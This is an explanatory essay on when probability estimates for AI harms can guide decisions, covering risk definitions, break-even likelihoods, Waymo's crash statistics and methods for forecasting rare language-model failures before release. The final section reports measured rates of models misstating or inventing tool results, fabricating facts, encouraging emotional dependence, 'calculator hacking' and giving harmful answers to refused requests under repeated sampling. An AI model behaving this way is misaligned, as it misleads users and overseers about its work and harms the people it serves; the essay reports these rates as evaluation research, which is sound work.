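# When Likelihood Estimates for AI Risks Are Useful, and When They Mislead

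## What a likelihood is, and when a decision needs one

A likelihood estimate states the probability that a particular event will happen within a given period. Governments, AI companies and insurers ask for such estimates when they decide how much to spend on preventing a harm from artificial intelligence, or whether to release a system. The harms range from self-driving car crashes, which happen often enough to count, to human extinction, which could happen only once. A likelihood is a good guide to action for some of these harms, but for others nobody can calculate one, or the estimate is so uncertain that it could equally justify taking a precaution or not taking it.

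In risk assessment, "likelihood" usually means "probability", and it can be expressed as a number or a word such as "unlikely". (Statisticians also use the term in a narrower technical sense.) Severity is how bad the harm would be if it happened. Risk combines the two. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines AI risk as the likelihood of events that AI causes or makes worse, together with the severity of their outcomes. The European Union's AI Act defines risk in much the same way. Under this definition, an AI model that can write malicious software is a hazard, meaning a source of possible harm, but that ability alone is not yet a risk. The risk also depends on who would use the model, how often, against whom and with what success.

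### Three questions about a risk

Kaplan and Garrick, two consultants who worked on nuclear safety, set out the standard way to break down a risk in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). They argued that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? Together, the three answers form a triplet of a scenario s, its probability p and the damage x. The risk is the whole list of triplets, R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}.

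Many people instead define risk as the probability of an undesired event times its consequences, an often-used definition recorded in TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*. A 1% yearly chance of losing €1 million is then a risk of €10,000 a year. Kaplan and Garrick found this misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people and the certainty of killing one person both come to one expected death. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) calls it a blind spot that an extremely severe harm can fall into the lowest category merely because its probability is small. Multiplication is still useful where losses are moderate and recur, and the break-even calculation below relies on it.

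The three questions don't need equal effort. Because likelihoods are hard to estimate, Gasiola and colleagues describe a "severity-first" procedure, in which a regulator first asks how bad the harm could be and seeks a probability estimate only if it could be severe enough. Many decisions can be made without a likelihood, such as the decision to repair a fault when the repair costs almost nothing.

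### Counting, calculating and judging

The most solid likelihoods come from counting. If a fleet of delivery robots makes 10,000 trips and has 40 collisions, the frequency is 0.4% per trip, and anyone with the records can check it.

When nobody has counted how often an event happens, a model may supply the figure. If each of two pumps fails on 1 start in 100, an engineer can calculate that both will fail together on 1 start in 10,000, provided that no single cause can stop both. That condition is part of the estimate, because if one power cut can stop both pumps, the true figure may be many times higher, and checking the multiplication won't reveal the error.

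For one-off events with no record and no trusted model, a likelihood has to come from personal judgement, as a degree of belief expressed as a number. Kaplan and Garrick explained what such a number means with a basket of 1,000 coupons, numbered 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence a blindfolded person has that the coupon they are about to draw will be numbered 632 or less. Somebody who gives a horse a 0.632 probability of winning tomorrow is reporting the same degree of confidence, although the race will take place only once.

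Real estimates usually mix these sources. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks by combining the likelihoods of successive steps. Data on most of the steps are scarce, so the inputs come from expert elicitation, a structured procedure for collecting probability judgements from specialists. Readers can mistake the output of such a model for a measurement when it is based largely on opinion.

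People have long disagreed about how personal a degree of belief may be. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, held that probability is the degree of confidence that the evidence dictates, and that two people with exactly the same evidence must arrive at the same number. This describes an ideal reasoner, but specialists looking at the same material often disagree. Murray and colleagues allow for this by running their simulation with one expert's answers at a time before they pool the results.

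Whether a probability comes from counted frequencies or from degrees of belief matters most for harms that have not happened yet. Gasiola and colleagues point out that someone who accepts only frequencies may put the probability of such a harm at zero, while someone who reasons from degrees of belief starts with a figure above zero and adjusts it as evidence arrives. They add that treating a lack of observations as a lack of risk gives companies that want a low rating a reason to collect little data.

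### Chance and ignorance

Suppose thousands of tosses have shown one coin to be fair, while a second coin, from a joke shop, may favour either side, and nobody knows which. The sensible probability of heads on the next toss is 50% for both coins. But another hundred tosses of each would barely move the estimate for the fair coin, and could move the estimate for the joke coin to 80%.

The uncertainty about the fair coin is chance variation, which no amount of study removes. The joke coin also involves epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and shrinks as evidence accumulates. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of some people in Los Angeles who put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. If asked whether it was risky to reach in for his letters, the man would have said no, and that would have been a reasonable answer given what he knew.

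Touzet and colleagues judge the uncertainty about advanced AI to be largely epistemic. The historical record is short, and outside researchers often cannot access the systems' inner workings. Developers build these systems by fitting billions of internal values to data rather than designing them part by part, so they have no blueprint from which to predict what the result will do. Laboratory tests help but give no certainty about behaviour in other settings.

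An estimate should show how much the assessor doesn't know. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, recommend giving a range when knowledge is limited, such as "between 25% and 50%" instead of "40%". This range, the estimate's error margin, covers the values the true likelihood could plausibly take. They also want assessors to grade the knowledge behind the range as strong, moderate or weak, so that a decision-maker can see whether more research might narrow it.

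A small amount of evidence can narrow the range of plausible rates at one end but not the other. In Kaplan's example, 100 mice receive a low dose of a substance and none falls ill. If the true rate of illness were 1 in 10, this result would occur in about 3 of every 100,000 experiments, so the experiment effectively rules out rates that high. But the same result would occur about 90% of the time at a rate of 1 in 1,000 and about 99% of the time at 1 in 10,000, so it does little to distinguish those two rates. Telling them apart would take thousands of mice.

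### Fixing the event and the period

Gasiola and colleagues note that when a forecaster gives a 40% chance of rain, listeners can take the number to refer to different events. They may think it means that rain fell on 40% of similar days in the past, or that rain will cover 40% of the area. They may also think it means that rain will fall for about 40% of the day, in which case some rain by evening is nearly certain.

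This ambiguity matters especially for AI systems because people use them so often. Suppose a chatbot has a 1 in 100 million chance of causing some serious harm in any one conversation. If the conversations are independent and equally risky, the chance of at least one such harm in n conversations is 1 − (1 − 0.00000001)ⁿ.

| Conversations | Expected number of harms | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
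| 1 | 0.00000001 | 0.000001% |
| 1 million | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 billion | 10 | 99.995% |

A company can describe a harm as extremely unlikely while a regulator describes it as almost certain, and both can be right, because the company means the chance that it happens in one conversation and the regulator means the chance that it happens at least once in a billion. A popular service may handle that many conversations in weeks or less. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies pick whichever reading gives them the lighter obligations.

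The assumption of independence may also be wrong. If the harm occurs only in batches of 100, say because a trick for misusing the chatbot spreads among its users, the expected number in a billion conversations is still 10, but the chance of seeing any drops to about 10%. The company would probably see no cases at first, then at some point 100 together.

Older industries deal with the problem by writing the unit into the rule. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely occur less than once per billion flight hours. Murray and colleagues convert this to one failure in 114,155 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. For a fleet that keeps 10,000 aircraft in the air day and night, the same rate means one failure about every 11 years.

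### The break-even likelihood

Kaplan and Garrick argued that no risk is acceptable in isolation. A rational person takes a risk only in return for something, so they have to ask what their options are and what costs, benefits and risks each one has. A likelihood is useful when it helps them choose between those options.

Meteorologists have studied the simplest choice of this kind, whether to take a precaution against bad weather, for about a century. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* describes it for users of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The precaution costs C whether or not the bad weather comes. Without it, bad weather causes a loss L. If the likelihood of bad weather is q, going unprotected costs qL on average. The precaution is worth taking on average when C is less than qL, so q must be greater than C/L, the break-even likelihood.

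The probability at which a precaution becomes worth taking varies considerably between users. Studies that Richardson cites put it at 12.5% for gritting winter roads, 3% for drying raisins and 2% to 5% for orchards. A road authority should therefore send out its lorries once the chance of ice passes 12.5%, even though ice won't form on most nights when the chance is 13%. Whether to guard against an event depends little on whether it is "likely" in the everyday sense.

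Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 1,000 units. It breaks even if the likelihood of the loss is 0.1%. If specialists put that likelihood somewhere between 1% and 10%, the precaution saves 10 to 100 units on average for each unit spent. The estimate is vague, but it is enough to justify the precaution, so paying for a more exact figure would be a waste of money for this decision.

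Suppose instead that the specialists say 0.01% to 1%. The precaution would then recover between a tenth of its cost and ten times its cost, so the estimate doesn't settle the decision. In percentage points, this range is about a ninth as wide as the range of 1% to 10%, but it is less useful because it contains the break-even likelihood. Even a range of 0.05% to 0.2% would be too wide for the same reason. A likelihood estimate, whether for car crashes or human extinction, settles the decision only when its whole error margin falls on one side of the break-even point.

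A serious objection to this test, from a strict expected-value view, is that a range can always be averaged and the average compared with 0.1%. Kaplan and Garrick's framework allows this approach, in which an analyst draws a probability curve over the possible frequencies and uses its mean as the probability for a single decision. But the mean depends on how the analyst weights the values. Equal weight on every value from 0.01% to 1% gives an average of about 0.5%, which is high enough to justify the precaution. Putting 95% of the weight on the bottom value and 5% on the top one gives about 0.06%, which is too low. If the evidence gives no reason to prefer one weighting, the decision depends on the analyst's assumption. It is then more honest to look for research that could narrow the range at a reasonable cost, or to decide openly on other grounds.

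Richardson names two conditions for the rule: the consequences must be expressible in numbers, and the user must care only about the average expense over the long run. Both hold well enough for a road authority, which faces the same choice on many nights every winter. The first condition fails when a loss has no agreed price. A company that one bad loss would bankrupt can't rely on a long-run average, so it should take precautions at likelihoods below C/L. Forecasts must also be reliable, meaning that events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. A weather service can check and correct this because it has fresh results every day. The simple version of the rule also requires that the precaution always works, and one that prevents the loss only half the time breaks even at 0.2% instead of 0.1%.

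### The arguments over numbers

A likelihood estimate can be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative. A quantitative estimate gives a figure or a range of figures. A semi-quantitative estimate picks one of several ordered levels, each standing for a numerical band or a score, as in the British government's National Risk Register. A qualitative estimate uses words alone; Paté-Cornell (2025) gives the example of calling a risk "small". Scales made of levels or words have technical faults of their own, which are part of the case for using numbers.

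A numerical estimate lets a regulator compare an AI risk with a better-known one from another industry, or with a fixed limit like the one for aircraft. Touzet and colleagues add that numbers are easier to combine when several risks affect one decision, and easier to break down into their components. Breaking a risk down also helps to find the weakest step. If five steps must succeed for an attack to work and AI makes a large difference to only one of them, the defences should go at that step.

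Murray and colleagues also argue that numerical estimates can be shown to be wrong. If a model predicts that AI will multiply the damage from cyberattacks by ten, and the yearly totals stay flat, the model contains an error that its builders must look for. A forecast that damage will rise "significantly" is consistent with almost any outcome. The argument is strong for harms that occur every year but weaker for rare ones, because decades may pass before a forecast can be checked. Even in cybersecurity, Murray and colleagues concede that AI abilities and attack patterns are changing together, which makes it hard to attribute a trend to any one cause.

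Numerical estimates can also give a false impression of precision. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) accept that scores are easier to compare and add up, but warn that they can compress uncertainty, especially when used to compare very different fields or allocate money. Touzet and colleagues, who favour numbers, also warn that people give too much weight to a figure, especially a precise-looking one, even when its accuracy is doubtful. Publishing the error margin partly solves this, but only if the people who repeat the figure also repeat the margin.

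A margin does not protect against a harm that is missing from the list. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) regard such missing harms as the central difficulty with advanced AI. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight described a kind of uncertainty in which people can name the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. Carpenter and colleagues argue that with AI, people cannot even name all the events. They contrast AI with medicines. Regulators do not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is, how to detect it and what it costs. Medicine took more than a century to develop the vocabulary and reporting systems needed to count such harms.

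The size of the gap is hard to judge from a model alone. Murray and colleagues say their scenarios lean towards familiar kinds of attack, which they think is defensible for a 12-month forecast. They also expect their method to understate the total when a few enormous losses make up much of the damage, and they advise modelling those losses separately.

Kaplan and Garrick answered this objection in 1981, after critics of a large American study of reactor safety said they were worried about the accidents nobody had thought of. They proposed adding a line labelled "other" to the list and estimating its probability like that of any other line. There is always some evidence for this estimate, because no accident of that kind has happened in all the years of operation. More generally, they thought it was a mistake to say that data can be too scarce to use probability, since probability is the tool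 for handling scarce data.

This reply is fair for reactors of a settled design but much less convincing for AI. A few years without a catastrophe are evidence about the systems in use during those years, and developers keep replacing those systems with more capable ones. The "other" line also needs an entry for damage, and Carpenter and colleagues observe that nobody can specify the losses from an event without knowing something about what could go wrong. Kaplan and Garrick also replied that every course of action, including not building reactors, has unlisted dangers, so the gap cannot by itself count against one option. That holds when the options are equally untried, but releasing a new kind of system is less tried than keeping a familiar one for another year.

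Carpenter and colleagues still want numerical estimates. They propose that one group invent detailed accounts of possible disasters and that insurance underwriters separately estimate how likely and how costly each would be. There is a precedent for estimating the losses this way. In 2024 the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program asked insurers what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, specifying the street corner, the wind and the amount of explosive. It did not ask them how likely such an attack was.

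## Self-driving cars: likelihoods counted from crashes

Car crashes are among the easiest harms from AI to count. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It publishes its crash rates beside an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance in the same places.

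| Outcome of crash | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo rate per million miles (95% interval) | Human rate per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 (0.002 to 0.03) | 0.21 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.37) | 1.61 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 3.77 | 82% (79% to 85%) |

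The counts in the table are calculated from Waymo's published rates and differences, so they may be off by one or two. The intervals are calculated from the counts using the exact Poisson method, a standard way to find which underlying rates are compatible with an observed number of random, independent events. The intervals treat the human rate as known, which introduces little error because that rate is based on billions of miles of driving.

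The number of Waymo crashes limits the precision of these estimates. The top of the interval is about a third higher than the bottom for the 183 injury crashes, but 14 times higher for the three serious crashes. Even the top of that wider interval is less than a sixth of the human rate, so the imprecision doesn't change the conclusion that Waymo's rate is lower.

The reduction has also held as the service grew. Waymo (2026) reported the same 82% reduction in injury crashes at 220 million miles, as did Waymo's earlier update at 170 million. Each total includes all the earlier miles, so the two figures aren't independent. Still, if the latest 100 million miles had been much worse than the rest, the figure would have fallen.

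### Making the comparison fair

Raw crash counts would make driverless cars look far worse than they are. US regulators have required the cars' operators to report even trivial contact, while people who scrape a bumper often drive away without reporting it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, reviewed several companies' reports for 2021 to 2024. According to its paper *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only 22% of 736 crashes on public roads were of a kind that a person would probably have reported to the police.

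Waymo therefore focuses on crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag, which both sides record more reliably. But regulators estimate that 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for airbag and serious-injury crashes, which probably favours the human drivers.

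The human and Waymo rates also have to come from similar roads. Waymo takes the human rate from police and mileage records for the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. The human injury rate is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. If Waymo compared its San Francisco cars with Phoenix drivers, the reduction would be 66% instead of 90%.

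A less obvious mistake is to use different units for human and robotaxi crash rates. Suppose two human drivers each go 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles. A robotaxi that goes 100 miles and hits somebody else's car has the same rate of crashed vehicles, but it looks twice as dangerous when compared with the human rate of one crash per 200 miles. Waymo counts crashed vehicles for both human drivers and its own cars.

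Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues applied this method to 56.7 million miles of data in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025). The paper found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's newest figures show 15 injury crashes of this type, where human drivers would have had 404.

Waymo's own staff did that work, so the outside checks carry more weight. IIHS classified the reports itself and found 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). IIHS also found that the injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's figure. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25.3 million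 miles instead of using police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Swiss Re found 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent cars with modern safety features.

### What critics dispute

Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, collected objections from several researchers. Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, noted that Waymo's cars had mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. The human rate leaves out freeways, so this is mainly a reason not to extend the result to faster roads. Liu also said in January that he had seen no unbiased analysis. The IIHS study, published in July, goes a good way towards providing one, although its mileage data still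 come from Waymo.

Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon, objected that about half of Waymo's miles in California are driven with no passenger, so there are fewer people in the car to hurt. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that airbags open whether or not anyone is on board. The airbag figures support this reply, since they show the same 82% reduction as the injury figures.

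Another of Koopman's objections, in *Limitations of Robotaxi Safety Claims with Phil Koopman* (2026), is harder to answer. A robotaxi that stops or brakes for no reason can put other road users in danger. Waymo counts the crash if somebody runs into the robotaxi, but leaves it out of the comparison if two other cars collide while swerving around it, because police records don't list untouched vehicles for human drivers either. This treats robotaxis and human drivers the same way, but if driverless cars cause more such crashes than people do, the comparison won't show it.

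People also disagree about which drivers to compare the cars with. Waymo uses all human drivers in the area, including drunk and exhausted ones. A city deciding whether to let robotaxis replace its taxis might care more about taxi drivers, but Waymo says there are no public data on their crashes and mileage across a wide range of outcomes. Impact NYC reported that Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire fleet but a significantly higher rate of serious ones. Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, rejects that finding. Three serious crashes in 271 million miles would be hard for any group of drivers to beat, so the two sides are probably counting different crashes.

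### When nothing has happened yet

Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta because its cars have had none there. The true rate of serious crashes is surely above zero, and statisticians have a simple rule for estimating how high it could be.

If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, since e⁻³ is 0.0498. So if no event occurs in n trials, the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n, because any higher p would produce at least one event more than 95% of the time. For Kaplan's 100 healthy mice, this "rule of three" gives an upper bound of 3%.

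| City | Miles with no serious crash | Upper bound per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The same "100%" is therefore stronger evidence in some cities than in others. In Los Angeles the bound is less than a third of the human rate, while in Austin it is only slightly below it. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about two serious crashes over the same distance, with a 15% chance of having none by luck, so the clean record there doesn't yet show that the cars are better.

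Deaths are rarer still. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Google's fleet had then driven about 1.3 million miles. In 2013, Americans died in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance the cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A test fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

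A fleet as safe as human drivers would average three deaths in 275 million miles, so it would have only a 5% chance of passing this test. A fleet would need to be much safer than human drivers to have a reasonable chance.

Measuring the death rate takes much longer than putting an upper limit on it. After x deaths, the 95% error margin is roughly 1.96/√x of the estimate, so getting within 20% takes about 96 deaths. At the death rate for human drivers, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving for the same 100 cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't establish the cars' safety by test-driving them before release.

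At about 4 million miles a week, Waymo must have passed 275 million miles in early July 2026. It drove those miles while carrying the public, so the evidence came too late to inform the decision to release the cars. Zipper reports two fatal crashes in the first 127 million of those miles, neither of which Waymo's cars directly caused. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, noted that this rate is higher than the American average of about one death per 80 million miles.

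That comparison is too weak to support a conclusion for or against Waymo. Two events in 127 million miles are compatible with a rate anywhere from 0.2 to 5.7 per 100 million miles, a range that includes the American average of 1.25. Raifman's figures also mix units in the way described above, since a death in a two-car crash counts once against the combined miles of both cars. Even if the total was still two at the end of June, the range would be 0.1 to 2.7, which still includes that average.

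So fatality rates can't yet be compared, as Waymo accepts. The distance required depends on how many deaths occur. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticised mileage targets in the billions for relying on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are only a few crashes, and proposed a method for records of zero to ten fatal crashes. By an exact calculation, the requirement is 275 million miles with no deaths, about 580 million with two, and more with each further death. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison would take about 2 billion miles.

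### New software and new cities

These calculations all assume that the trials are alike. Waymo's total combines many versions of its software, and Koopman argues that companies should "reset the odometer" after each major update. Waymo answers that splitting the miles would leave too few crashes in each part to analyse, and that researchers routinely pool different versions of features such as automatic emergency braking when they study them.

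How much a reset would matter depends on the harm. If an update made the cars as bad as human drivers, the fleet would have about 15 injury crashes in a week instead of its usual three, and the company would notice almost at once, though only after people had been hurt. To rule out the human rate of serious crashes, the fleet would have to drive 14 million miles without one, which would take less than four weeks. For deaths, it would have to drive 275 million miles, which would take more than 15 months, and there would be newer software by then. The company may therefore never have enough miles on its current software to rule out the human rate of deaths.

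Updates also weaken the assumption of independence, because every car runs the same program. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco left many Waymo cars standing in intersections at the same time. That month the company also issued a recall because its cars were driving past stopped school buses. Missy Cummings of George Mason University suggested that a faulty update might be the reason. A dangerous fault like this may not show up in the crash count until a car hits a child.

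A new city has different streets, drivers and weather. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, which suggests that the next city will probably also see a reduction, though its size is uncertain. None of the five places gets much snow, so there is almost no evidence about how the cars drive in it. Early results from a new place can also mislead. In a small sample from Austin, IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's later count there shows 84% fewer injury crashes, although the two studies define a crash differently.

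Insurers have long used credibility weighting for this. They start from the record elsewhere and shift weight to the local record as it grows. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* applies this method to pricing insurance for robotaxis that enter new cities.

### Why this count can be used

Among other driverless car companies, IIHS found 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise, which General Motors has since closed, and 10 for Amazon's Zoox. Neither company published its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types across all companies, which can't show how often any of them crash. Koopman adds that Waymo's results don't apply to other companies.

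Waymo's injury rate is usable because injury crashes have a shared definition, the cars have made enough trips for many to occur, and the rate can be compared with that of human drivers on the same streets. Conditions have also stayed stable enough for the rate to hold from one update to the next. The definition has to be checked for changes, because in 2025 regulators stopped requiring reports of some minor incidents, which would have lowered a count of all reported crashes even if the cars drove exactly as before. Injury crashes still have to be reported.

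The crash count has informed Waymo's expansion, and the company cites it as a reason to expect similar results in new areas. Waymo approves each software version on other evidence, including simulation and road tests, and then uses the crash count to check whether its approval process works. For a city choosing between these cars and average human drivers on safety alone, the break-even likelihood is the human rate. For injuries, the whole error margin of 0.58 to 0.78 per million miles is far below the human rate of 3.77. For deaths, the margin still includes the human rate, so a city that cares mainly about deaths has to decide without the death count.

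## Rare failures of language models: likelihoods extrapolated from tests

Developers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, count failures much as Waymo counts crashes, but they want to know the failure rate before release. They may test a new model on a few thousand prompts, the messages it responds to, and the public may then send it a billion a day. A failure that occurs once in a million answers will probably not appear in the tests but will occur about a thousand times a day in use.

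Many tests also take only one answer to each prompt, although a model generates its words partly at random and can answer the same prompt differently each time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse such requests. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it was set to produce the most probable word at every step. When word choice was partly random and the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%. A model that passes the usual test may therefore still have a small chance of failing on the same prompts.

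### Extending the line

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, use these small chances to forecast failures too rare to appear in a short test. They first estimate, for each test prompt, the probability p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. If a prompt produces 3 bad answers in 1,000, p is about 0.3%, and the model would probably pass a test that sampled only one answer.

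They then look only at the prompts with the highest probabilities. Let Q(n) be the value of p that one prompt in n exceeds. In a test of 1,000 prompts, Q(100) is roughly the tenth-highest value and Q(1,000) is roughly the highest. If users send 100,000 prompts, the highest p among them should be near Q(100,000), which the test is too small to measure directly.

To estimate it, the researchers use extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the height of rare floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three patterns, even when the samples come from very different distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that one of these patterns, the Gumbel distribution, fits the score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. The share of prompts scoring above ψ, written S(ψ), then follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

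ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.

At the level that one prompt in n exceeds, S is 1/n. Solving for the score and converting it back to a probability gives the forecast:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a, and Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then shrinks −ln Q(n) by the same factor, and in this invented example it halves.

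| Number of prompts | −ln Q(n) | Failure probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 0.00001% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 14% |

A developer who tested 1,000 prompts would find none that failed more than about once in 3,000 answers, but should expect 100,000 prompts to include one that fails about once in seven. The result depends heavily on the slope. If −ln Q(n) shrank to 0.6 of its value with each tenfold increase in prompts, instead of 0.5, that prompt would fail 6% of the time rather than about 14%.

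The same line gives the share of prompts that fail more often than a chosen threshold. It also gives the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n prompts once, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Jones and colleagues found that this chance can be high even when no single prompt fails often.

### How accurate the extrapolation was

To check the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They tested 100 to 1,000 prompts and used the results to forecast how likely the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 others was to cause a failure. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000.

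The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50. The 28% of forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must therefore have missed by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the average error was still less than 2 percentage points. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates matter more than overestimates here because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

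These figures are probabilities of one exact sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating any answers. They leave out every other wording that would give the same information. In a smaller experiment, the researchers generated answers and searched them for a keyword, and the average error fell to a factor of about 1.5. The probabilities there were large enough to measure with a few hundred answers, which probably made them easier to forecast.

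Drawing enough answers to measure rarer failures takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers when they used importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They draw answers from an altered model that fails more often, then weight each failure by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. A bad answer that is 1,000 times as probable under the altered model therefore counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 answers, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

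Jones and colleagues checked extrapolations of up to about a thousandfold, whereas going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion would be a millionfold. They expect the line to continue that far, but confirming this would take a billion prompts. They also tested their forecasts on more prompts from the same generator, not on messages from real users.

### Forecasts checked against real use

OpenAI has made that comparison for more common failures. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take conversations that users had with an earlier model, cut each one off before an answer, and have the new model write that answer. Another model then checks the new answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of answers showing each kind is the forecast, which they compare with the rate the same check finds in real conversations after release.

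The table shows eight of the 20 results for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, as rates per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast | Observed | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
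| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Support for extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 across several models. But for GPT-5.4, five of the 20 forecasts were too low by more than a factor of two, while none was too high by 50% or more.

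Suppose a company would delay a release if some behaviour exceeded 10 cases per 100,000 answers. A forecast of 1.7 would be enough to decide against a delay if forecasts were never wrong by much more than a factor of 1.5. But they are occasionally wrong by a factor of 21, so the true rate could exceed 10. For calculator hacking, relying on the forecast would have led to the wrong decision.

The simulation's forecasts did better than OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that caused trouble for earlier models. Over three releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, and the usual test did so in seven.

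Assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model was a harder baseline to beat. The simulation was closer than this baseline for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. It did better for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers care most about behaviours that change this much, but nobody can identify them before release.

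The test was also less strict than one in which every forecast was made before release. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts in March, then improved the simulation and registered new ones in April, after the release but before they looked at the results. They later corrected two mistakes that had made their method look better than it was.

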